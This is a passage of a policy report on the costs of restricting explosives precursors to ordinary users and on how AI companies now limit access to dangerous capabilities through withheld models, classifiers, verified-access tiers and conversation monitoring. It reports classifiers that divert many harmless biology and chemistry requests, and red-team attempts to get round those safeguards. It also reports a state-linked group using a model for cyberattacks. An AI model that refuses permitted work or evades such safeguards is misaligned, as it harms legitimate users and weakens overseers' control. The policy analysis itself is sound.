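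The threshold can be very low for a cheap rule. By the time the British scheme was ready in 2014, the Home Office had cut its estimate of licensing costs to £20.7 million over ten years. National authorities told the European Commission that one recent attack had cost more than €100 million. Britain's scheme would cover its estimated cost if it prevented one attack of that size every few decades. The estimate leaves out costs such as lost sales, but these would have to be many times larger than the estimate to make the threshold seem high.

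Officials use the same method for other weapons. When the UK government (2022) assessed new controls on ammunition, it lacked data on how much they would reduce gun crime, so it calculated that they would have to prevent two homicides or 451 robberies over ten years to justify their cost. Most people can judge whether that is plausible more easily than they can judge a sum of money.

A low threshold shows only that a rule would not have to prevent many attacks to justify its cost. In the starting case, the 20 per cent is calculated entirely from the cost of the rule, the frequency of attacks and the loss from each one, so two rules that cost the same have the same threshold even if one prevents half of all attacks and the other prevents none. The method can rule out a policy that would have to prevent more attacks than anyone expects it to. Judging any other policy still requires evidence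 of how many attacks it prevents.

Counting attacks afterwards is unlikely to show whether a rule worked. If the rule in the starting case prevents 20 per cent of attacks, the country can expect four in ten years instead of five. But attacks come at irregular intervals, so there is a 44 per cent chance of four or fewer even if the rule is useless, and a 37 per cent chance of five or more if it is effective. Researchers would need roughly 700 years of figures from before the rule and 700 from after it to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Combining figures from 27 similar countries that all adopted the rule at once would reduce this to about 26 years on each side, provided nothing else changed.

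## What did the controls cost ordinary users?

Most ordinary users lost little when governments restricted precursors, because few of them bought the stronger products and many who did could switch to something else. A small number of hobbyists and specialist shops lost much more. The controls also reduced people's privacy, put innocent buyers under suspicion and may have led sellers to treat customers unequally. The evidence is strongest on the lost use of products and weakest on unequal treatment.

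### Lost uses and lost sales

When the European Commission planned the present EU law in 2018, it reviewed the main household uses of the chemicals and found a substitute for nearly all of them. Someone with a blocked drain could use a weaker acid or an enzyme cleaner. Owners of swimming pools and fish tanks could adjust the water with other acids, which were reportedly safer, more effective and no more expensive. Model cars and aircraft could run on fuel containing less nitromethane. The Commission acknowledged a few exceptions, such as etching circuit boards at home with strong sulphuric acid.

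Households used only an estimated 0.5 per cent of all sulphuric acid. That figure may understate their loss, because industry uses so much of the acid that this share could still supply many homes. Substitutes also have drawbacks. The European Commission noted that people may need more of a weaker product to get the same result, which means more packaging and sometimes a higher bill. It also noted that chlorine may be worse for the environment than the hydrogen peroxide it replaces.

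Substitutes satisfy hobbyists less easily than householders. A householder may accept another product that cleans just as well, but an amateur chemist may want a particular chemical for an experiment, and model racers care about small differences in performance. The European Commission conceded that its strictest option, a full ban covering a longer list of chemicals, would force many private buyers to give up some hobbies or activities. Most member states have since chosen to impose a ban themselves, though on a shorter list.

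The National Academies counted the loss to ordinary users as "forgone use and surplus". Surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what it costs. Suppose a hobbyist would pay €30 for a bottle that sells for €10, so her surplus is €20. After a ban, she pays €8 for a weaker product that is worth €12 to her, and her surplus falls to €4. The ban has cost her €16, or the full €20 if no substitute works.

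Nobody has added up these losses, but the Home Office estimated that 525 to 9,800 people would apply for licences and that licensing would cost about £2.1 million a year. If all 9,800 had gone without the chemicals, each would have had to lose about £210 a year for their losses to match that cost. With 525 people, each would have had to lose about £4,000. Lost use therefore probably cost less money than licensing, unless many more people wanted the chemicals than would have applied for a licence.

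Small firms bore more of the lost sales than large ones. A big retailer can sell substitutes, but a shop that specialises in strong model fuel may have little else to sell. The European Commission expected sales of weaker and alternative products to make up for much of the loss across the chemical industry, but those gains could go to different firms from the ones that lost sales. It also noted that many small companies belong to no trade association, so they are less likely to hear about new rules in time or to influence them.

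### The rocket hobbyists' case

Many of the motors used by American rocket hobbyists burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant, which ATF had classified as an explosive since its first list of explosives in 1971. The classification brought the propellant under federal rules on permits, records and storage. In 2000 two hobbyist groups, the Tripoli Rocketry Association and the National Association of Rocketry, sued over the classification and won.

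ATF argued that the propellant met the federal definition of an explosive because it works by deflagration, a form of rapid burning. In 2006 an appeals court rejected the classification because ATF had never clearly explained it or the standards behind it. ATF reconsidered and in October confirmed the classification, relying on a threshold for how fast a material burns. The hobbyists produced evidence that the propellant could burn more slowly than the threshold.

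Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ended the dispute in *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009). He found that ATF had dismissed the hobbyists' evidence without giving any reason, and he struck down the classification. He could have left it in force while ATF tried again, but the hobbyists had already waited nine years, and removing the classification did not appear to pose "any serious threat to the public's health or safety".

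According to ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009), people no longer needed a federal licence or permit to make, buy or transport the propellant, or motors that contained no other regulated material. Federal rules on records and storage no longer applied to the propellant or those motors either. Igniters and some black-powder motors were still regulated, so some hobbyists may still have needed a permit. ATF also encouraged permit holders to keep storing the propellant in secure magazines.

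Stokes and Howell report in *Rocket Group Praises Judge's Ruling* that Hal Ellis, president of a Tulsa rocketry club, said the classification had badly hurt the hobby. Club members blamed an overreaction to the attacks of September 2001, although by then the classification was 30 years old and the lawsuit had already begun. They may have felt the rules more after May 2003, when people who bought explosives within their own state also began to need permits. It is unclear how many people gave up rocketry or never started.

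The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled only on ATF's reasoning and did not give the hobbyists a right to their hobby. Judge Walton noted that ATF could write a better rule or ask Congress to name the propellant in the law. Still, the duty to give reasons protected users from a control that ATF could not justify. Two national associations took nine years to enforce that duty, and someone who etches circuit boards at home may have no association to bring such a case.

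### How the European Commission scored privacy

In 2018 the European Commission scored three options for their effects on fundamental rights, from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive), compared with leaving the law as it was:

| Option | Personal data | Non-discrimination | Freedom to do business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better guidance, no new law | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| End registers, keep bans and licences | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
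| Ban all private sales, record professional purchases in real time | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

The middle option, which became the basis of the present law, scored 0 on personal data because officials expected two effects that might cancel out. Shops would stop recording the names of private buyers, but any country that replaced its register with licensing would collect identity and criminal-record details from applicants.

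The strictest option scored worst on privacy because sellers would have had to send the authorities details of each professional purchase as it happened, and professional users are a far larger market than the public. Its ban on private sales would have required almost no data about private buyers. The European Commission concluded that the gains did not appear to justify the interference with people's right to data protection, and it rejected the whole option as disproportionate.

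Cost mattered more than privacy in that decision. Officials scored the options on 15 items, one of which was personal data. The strictest option totalled −3, against +11 for the option they chose. It lost 1.5 points on personal data and 9.5 on cost and paperwork.

The 0 for the chosen option was also somewhat generous, because the European Commission's explanation of the score did not mention the records that sellers now keep on professional users. These records stay with the seller unless an inspector or the police ask for them, so they are less intrusive than real-time reporting, but they still reduce professional users' privacy somewhat.

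### Limits on data in European law

European law treats collecting a buyer's details as an interference with privacy, even if the police never look at them. The collection must have a proper purpose and be proportionate, going no further than that purpose requires. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2010), the official who advises EU institutions on privacy, applied this test to the first proposal for a law on explosives precursors.

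The proposal required sellers to record licensed sales and report suspicious ones, but its only safeguard was a general instruction to follow data-protection law. It did not define "suspicious" or say which details sellers should record, how long anyone could keep them or who could see them. The European Data Protection Supervisor considered suspicious-transaction reports the most sensitive part of the proposal and wanted clear criteria, so that sellers would not report too many people or single them out by race, nationality, religion or politics.

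EU lawmakers and national authorities have since followed only some of the advice:

| Advice in 2010 | Later rules and practice |
|---|---|
| Keep sales records for two years at most | Sellers keep them for 18 months |
| Delete reports within two years unless an investigation is under way | Each country sets its own time limits |
| Include only the name, licence number, items and grounds for suspicion in a report | Sellers may add a physical description, camera footage and car details |
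| Define what is suspicious | Sellers need "reasonable grounds", and guidelines list warning signs |
| Review the law's effects on rights as well as security | The evaluation was still unfinished in September 2026 |

The first Regulation, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2013, dealt with data protection mainly by requiring countries to follow the general EU directive.

The time limit on keeping reports matters because most of them probably concern innocent people. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that without a limit, these people could stay on a "black-list" for far too long. Its opinion cited *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated the privacy of people without convictions by keeping their DNA for long periods. The judgment suggests that police need a specific reason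 to keep information about someone once a suspicion has proved unfounded, but it does not settle how long they may keep a record of a chemical purchase, which reveals much less than DNA does.

The opinion also advised against using the records for unrelated purposes, such as tax or immigration inquiries. People fearing such inquiries might otherwise avoid applying for a licence. It recommended telling licence holders that sellers would record their purchases and might report them.

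### Sellers' records in American law

The US Constitution protects buyers' details much less once a business holds them. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. But in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the telephone numbers they dial, because they have already given that information to a company. Police therefore do not conduct a search when they obtain it. Under this reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, police can also read a shop's sales records without a warrant unless a statute forbids it.

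In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for records of a mobile phone's past locations. It ruled five to four that police needed a warrant to obtain seven days or more of these records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. Chief Justice John Roberts kept the exception narrow and left ordinary business records unprotected, as the Washington Examiner's *The right to be left alone* explains.

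The Court widened the exception on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get location data from Google for phones near the scene, including about two hours of data on Okello Chatrie. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that six of the nine justices considered this a search, even though it covered a short period and Chatrie had turned on the tracking feature himself. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

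Neither case involved purchase records, and lawyers can argue either way about those. A pharmacy log resembles the bank records in *Miller* in some ways. It lists a few facts about each sale, and customers do not consult or edit it as they might their own location history, which the majority in *Chatrie* compared to a personal journal. But people can hardly avoid buying medicine, and a database that links purchases across many shops for years reveals more than a single logbook. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their pharmacists or doctors.

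Law professor Daniel Solove wrote on the TeachPrivacy blog (2026) that the Court seemed close to abandoning the third-party doctrine. Other courts still apply it. Pennsylvania's highest court recently held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches (Fallon, 2026). Police can probably still obtain most records of chemical purchases without a warrant, but that is less certain than it was before 2018.

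Even if the courts required warrants, buyers might gain little. Solove cited a study in which judges eventually approved 98 per cent of warrant applications and spent a median of three minutes reviewing each. The Fourth Amendment also mainly limits how the government obtains a record. It does not stop a shop from keeping the record for decades, whereas European law limits what the shop may collect and store.

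### Innocent people under suspicion

The Norwegian security service found nothing of concern about 127 of the 139 people it decided to contact after the Oslo attack. In Indiana and Tennessee, buying too much cold medicine was once enough to make someone a suspect. These examples show that controls can draw police attention to innocent people, but not how often this happens or how much it harms them.

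EU countries count the reports they receive but not how many concern innocent people. Complaints are a poor guide to that number or to the harm done, because many of those people never learn that a seller reported them and so cannot challenge the report. The European Data Protection Supervisor pointed out that buyers would normally have a right to find out, but that telling them could discourage sellers from reporting. He accepted that the law might need an exception to this right, but wanted it to be explicit and to come with a way to seek redress.

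Governments could learn more by publishing how many reports led only to a records check, how many led to a visit or a search, and how many the police closed without finding anything. They could also say how long they kept the names. None of these figures would identify anyone or reveal which warning signs the police consider most useful.

Wrongful refusals are also hard to count, since customers who are turned away may go elsewhere. The National Academies expected some sellers to reject valid licences or identity cards. British sellers have a reason to be cautious, because they can go to prison for selling to an unlicensed buyer or failing to report a suspicious one, but usually lose only the sale if they refuse an honest customer.

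### Unequal treatment

The National Academies warned that sellers who are allowed to refuse any suspicious customer might also act on prejudice, against businesses as well as private customers. The European Commission thought that discussing the warning signs with sellers and authorities would help reduce discrimination based on customers' appearance or background, so it gave its guidance-only option a score of +0.5 on non-discrimination.

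The warning signs may affect some groups more than others. Someone who speaks the local language poorly may struggle to explain a purchase, and someone without a bank account has to pay in cash. A shop assistant may notice either, though neither is much evidence that the person is planning an attack.

The rules themselves treat some applicants unequally. Foreign citizens applying for a British licence must obtain a police certificate from their own country, which may be slow or impossible for a refugee. Officials require the certificate because British police records will not show a conviction abroad, but the rule places an extra burden on people because of their nationality, including those with no criminal record anywhere.

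The European Data Protection Supervisor recommended banning authorities and sellers from recording race, religion or political opinions when they handle licences and reports. That would make open discrimination harder, but it would also remove the information needed to tell whether sellers report one group more than another, so a serious disparity could go undetected.

Test purchases could measure discrimination without recording real customers' ethnicity. Inspectors of different ethnic backgrounds would visit similar shops, ask for the same product and give the same explanation. If shops refused 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, about 200 visits by each group would usually detect the difference. European inspectors already pose as customers, so they could add this test at modest cost.

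Unequal treatment could also weaken security. The European Data Protection Supervisor argued that protecting people's data helps combat racism, which can help prevent radicalisation and recruitment into terrorism, but gave no evidence of how large this effect might be. A simpler risk is that a seller who watches for customers of a particular background will pay less attention to everyone else. Such a seller might have overlooked the Oslo bomber, a Norwegian who posed as a farmer.

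### Why governments accepted these costs

Governments had serious reasons to accept some loss of freedom and privacy. The UK government's *Consultation on the UK implementation of the European Union regulation* stated that homemade explosives had featured in more than 70 per cent of attacks in the United Kingdom since the late 1990s. It also said the rules should still allow legitimate uses at home. According to the European Commission, only one of the European countries with licensing reported ten or more applications a year for hydrogen peroxide, nitromethane or nitric acid, though low need is only one possible explanation for the low numbers.

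Restrictions can also protect users and the people around them. Attackers have thrown sulphuric acid at people, and health authorities classify nitromethane as possibly causing cancer. Someone who switches to a milder product may be safer, even if they would have preferred the stronger one.

Victims of bombings have rights too, above all the right to life. The European Commission left this right out of its fundamental-rights scores because it had already counted security benefits under effectiveness. The −0.5 for its chosen option therefore measures only how the option limited rights, and does not mean that the law would harm rights overall.

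An attack can kill dozens of people, while most restrictions inconvenience each user only slightly, but the two are hard to weigh against each other because nobody knows how many attacks the controls prevent. Some burdens are also easier to justify than others. Asking householders to use a weaker drain cleaner barely inconveniences them and keeps a dangerous product out of general sale. Storing a harmless applicant's details for 25 years, as Britain does, is harder to defend.

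## How is access to dangerous AI capabilities restricted now?

AI companies also sell a product that millions of people use lawfully and a few could use to cause great harm. A model that finds software flaws for a developer to fix can find the same flaws for a thief. As of December 2026, companies restrict such capabilities with versions of most of the methods that governments use for chemicals. The main difference is that the companies mostly decide for themselves whom to serve and what to record, because the US Congress has passed none of the main bills to regulate the most advanced models.

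### Withholding a model or a discovery

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave access to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to TechTarget.

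This was a ban for everyone else, and Anthropic needed no information about the people it kept out. In June it was still planning a programme that would let security organisations apply more systematically. Until it began, a small firm's chances of access depended largely on whether Anthropic chose it as a partner.

In September, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company had judged that Astra had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity.

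Companies can also withhold discoveries made with their models. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers found flaws in some of the cryptography that secures internet traffic. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

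The secrecy gives organisations time to switch to newer standards without the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. But secrecy protects only against people who cannot find the same weaknesses themselves, and both companies acknowledge that other laboratories are doing similar research.

### Weakening the public version

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has more safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. The classifiers also look for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model.

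At the launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Many people never ask about biology or chemistry, but the classifiers diverted most requests on those subjects, so a biology student might rarely have got an answer from the stronger model.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. As with sellers' reports of suspicious purchases, nearly all the people affected are probably innocent, because attackers are rare. But each mistake harms the user much less than a wrongful report to the police would, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model.

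The early tests were encouraging but not conclusive. With the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way round the safeguards and did not find one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent every such method. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect attackers before they use one at scale, which means it also has to monitor users.

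The safeguards also made the model harder for outsiders to evaluate. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker model. Some testers also withheld their confidential questions because Anthropic would keep a copy.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and Moonshot cannot screen requests to those copies.

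These two methods affect privacy differently. Moonshot could remove material from training without knowing anything about its users, just as a manufacturer can dilute a disinfectant without knowing who will buy it. Anthropic has to scan every request with classifiers to determine which model should answer it.

### Licensing users

Companies offer several of the restricted capabilities only to verified users, a practice called trusted access. It works much like a licence for chemicals, except that the company sets the conditions and decides who meets them.

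OpenAI started a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity with automated identity checks in February 2026, and in April it announced further tiers for people who provided more evidence that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The Stack described Blue as a tier for defensive work, while Red also allows authorised users to test whether an attack would succeed.

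Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. This was the arrangement in late November 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | General models with fewer refusals | Specialised hacking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | None |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Also GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after separate approval |

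Someone with Blue access can still use Astra, but normally with the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI therefore checks users more strictly for its more capable models, much as European law allows licences for dangerous chemicals only up to a certain concentration.

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, identity verification includes a government identity document and a know-your-customer check. Individuals must also register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI required existing members to have one by 1 October 2026. The key makes it harder for a thief to bypass the identity check by taking over a verified account.

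An organisation applying for Daybreak may have to describe its security work, its intended use of the models and the accounts it will use. OpenAI weighs this information along with the risks and the applicant's ability to improve security more widely. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval. An approved organisation may use Daybreak only for internal work, on systems that it owns or has explicit permission to test, and may not resell access or pass it on to customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, it must also give OpenAI the internet addresses it will connect from.

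The applicant's account of the intended use resembles an end-user declaration and has a similar weakness. OpenAI can confirm that a security firm exists more easily than it can confirm that a client gave the firm permission to test a particular network. Unlike a chemical shop, which usually learns nothing more once the customer leaves, OpenAI can see an approved user's requests, and it keeps some safeguards in place even for Red members. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company's checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

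Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI may offer another attempt at verification, but its support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. People in some regions cannot get Daybreak. OpenAI once corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the people the fault had affected. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. By contrast, the EU Regulation allows people to appeal if a European government refuses them a chemicals licence.

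In June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme that would give a small number of researchers from life-science organisations access to Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this kind of design. The same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, but a safety system usually has only the words to go on, so it may refuse an honest researcher or help an attacker. The paper proposes sorting risky answers into categories and giving each category only to users the company has verified for it. A verified microbiologist could then get detailed answers about viruses but not about breaking into computers, and an unverified user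 could get neither.

The design should reduce both kinds of mistake, but only if the company judges the answer and the user correctly. If it puts a harmless answer in a restricted category, ordinary users lose it, and if it verifies a dishonest applicant, that person gets everything in the category. The paper offers a conceptual framework, not a tested system, so its title is more confident than its evidence justifies. The design also requires researchers who need more access to give up some privacy by identifying themselves and explaining their work, while the public can keep using the ordinary model without showing a passport.

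### An order based on nationality

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, arguing that it had no choice, and later restored them.

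Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality to keep serving Americans, whereas a chemical shop can ask a single customer for a passport. Anthropic could not do this immediately, so a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off citizens. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, AI companies now need to consider whether to have controls for assessing users' nationality. With such controls, a future order would interrupt fewer people's access, but the companies would hold more personal information about all their users.

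### Monitoring conversations

AI companies monitor ordinary users mainly by screening what they type. A chemical seller sees a purchase and perhaps hears a reason for it, but an AI company can examine the whole conversation, including questions a user might not ask another person.

Anthropic expanded its monitoring when it launched Fable 5. Previously, some organisations could use its models without Anthropic keeping their prompts or the models' answers. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, it began keeping both for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as an espionage or extortion campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. American pharmacies link their records of cold medicine sales for a similar reason.

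The new rule made no difference to people on Anthropic's consumer plans, because the company already kept their conversations. The users who lost privacy were professionals, as with Europe's 2019 rules on precursors.

Automated systems assess the stored data first, and by default no Anthropic employee can read it. If the systems flag a conversation as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it. Each viewing is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company has also promised not to train new models on business data that it keeps under this rule.

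Consumers have less protection. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lets people opt out of having their conversations used for training. Even if they opt out, Anthropic may use conversations it has flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content. In 2025 its rules let it keep a consumer's flagged conversations for up to two years, longer than the 18 months for which European sellers keep records of restricted chemicals.

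Business customers objected to the 30-day rule, and Anthropic responded when it launched Fable 5.1 at the end of August, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that combines automated monitoring with the option of keeping the data on computers the customer controls. The system was still being introduced in November, so Anthropic's *Covered Models* offered eligible organisations a temporary exemption from storage. The company still screens their requests as they arrive. This suggests that the company can monitor use without always keeping a lasting copy of what people write, although large customers were the ones who obtained this concession.

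When monitoring finds misuse, a company can close the account, warn the victims or go to the authorities. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its model to try to break into about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days the company banned the group's accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). By Anthropic's account the attackers had already succeeded in a few cases, so the monitoring only limited the damage.

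*Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes when OpenAI might contact the police. If its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. The team may refer the case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said at the time that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The threshold for referral is much higher than the one for European chemical sellers, who must report any purchase they have reasonable grounds to suspect. The higher threshold should lead to fewer reports of innocent people, but it may miss someone planning an attack months ahead.

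AI companies' published cases, like the success stories about chemical sellers, do not show what share of attackers monitoring catches or how many innocent users had their conversations read by a stranger.

### Checking customers for computing power

Developers need enormous computing power to train an advanced model, and many rent it from cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed using those companies as a checkpoint. The US government would set a computing power threshold high enough to exclude most customers. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above it, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. They could also cut off a customer's access later, which a chip seller can't do once the chips are sold.

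This was a form of supplier supervision, and people who only chat with a model would not have noticed it. It was meant to reveal who was building powerful models, so it would have done little about the misuse of finished models, which takes far less computing power than training them.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing power the customer rented. To find out which customers were foreign, the companies would have had to ask American customers too. They would have collected details from foreign customers including names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

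The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for the reports on AI training. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order that called for the identity checks.

### Licensing models instead of users

The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary cooperation to review new models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a way for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. In August officials finished working out what to ask of developers, but they had still not published the details in September, according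 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Three proposals in Congress would replace this arrangement with binding law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over release |
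|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |

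Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, but the developer, not the user, would hold it. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the reviews are less voluntary in practice than the executive order suggests.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A government testing centre could also limit how quickly a company increases its models' capabilities. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. For comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview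 to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months.

The bills have little bipartisan support. In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) named three Republicans and three Democrats behind the original FRONTIER Act. By early December, Obernolte, its leading Republican, had not formally joined the revised version, and the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer.

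All three proposals mainly regulate developers, so their effect on ordinary users would depend on what a regulator demanded before it let a model go on sale. If it required the developer to remove a dangerous ability, users would lose that ability without giving up any privacy. If it required the developer to verify everyone who wanted the ability, users could keep it but would have to identify themselves.

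## Which lessons carry over to AI?

Most lessons from chemical controls carry over to AI only in part. The lesson that fits best, and the least encouraging one, is that people who cannot get something from one source look for another. For AI, the other source is usually an open-weight model, and the best of these are only months behind the models that companies restrict.

Two works already take ideas for AI from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, study it as a guide for agreements between countries. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, borrows from the convention's way of sorting chemicals by risk. Neither is about people who buy acid or fertiliser in shops, so the comparisons between AI and shops and their customers are inferences from the chemical evidence, and a study of AI users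 could overturn them.

### Weakening the product

European shoppers can buy the weaker grade of a restricted chemical without giving their names, because the rule limits the chemical's concentration rather than who can buy it. Similarly, AI users keep their privacy when a developer changes the model itself, as Moonshot did by leaving material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. They lose some privacy when a company puts a filter in front of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because the filter has to scan every request.

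Removing a dangerous ability from an AI model is harder than diluting a disinfectant. Wybitul notes that abilities are hard to define and hard to remove from a trained model without side effects, and that many methods hide knowledge instead of deleting it. Dilution also works because most household jobs need a weaker solution than a bomb does. Software security has little gap of this kind between lawful and harmful uses, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. The gap may be wider in biology, since few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses.

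### Recording who the user is

The EU abolished registers after the European Commission said attackers had reportedly bought precursors under their real names, though it gave no figures. An AI company that only checks passports would likewise not deter anyone who expects to die in an attack or does not mind being caught. Wybitul expects simple identity checks, at a one-off cost of under $2 per user, mainly to leave a trail for investigators and to deter some people. For the riskiest answers he would require something harder to get, such as a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

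Identity checks may deter more people from misusing AI than they did from misusing chemicals, because many hackers are thieves who want to avoid prison and spend what they steal. A group that works for a foreign government has less to fear from being identified, and anyone could use a stolen or borrowed identity, as some buyers of cold medicine did.

An AI company can also compare a verified user's requests with what the user promised to do. This partly offsets the weakness of an identity record, but it requires more monitoring.

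### Licensing the few who need more

Licensing placed little burden on European governments because most countries that offered it received only a few applications a year. Verifying users of AI in biology could be a similarly small burden. Wybitul estimated from data on how people use Anthropic's models that even a crude system, which demanded verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. He compares this with an existing type of filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5 per cent.

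The number of people who have to verify themselves depends on how many different users ask about pathogens. Suppose 1,000 people ask 100 questions each, and 850 of those questions are about pathogens. If ten biologists ask 85 each, only those ten have to verify themselves. If 850 people ask one each, most users do. The first pattern is probably closer to normal use, but the second might be during an epidemic.

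Cybersecurity is a worse fit, because programmers routinely look for flaws in their own code. They are more like the farmers in the unfinished American fertiliser plan, which would have covered at least 64,950 buyers, than the few people who race model cars on strong fuel. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has made a similar point about Anthropic's restricted Mythos. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai wants advanced defensive tools to reach small security teams and open-source developers. Z.ai is a competitor, but these teams and developers do exist, and they are the least likely to have a compliance department to fill in the forms.

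Licences can also exclude people because of the country they live in or come from. Wybitul acknowledges that some certificates are not available everywhere and suggests that, in the meantime, companies manually approve researchers who cannot get them. Refugees who need a foreign police certificate for a British chemicals licence face a similar problem.
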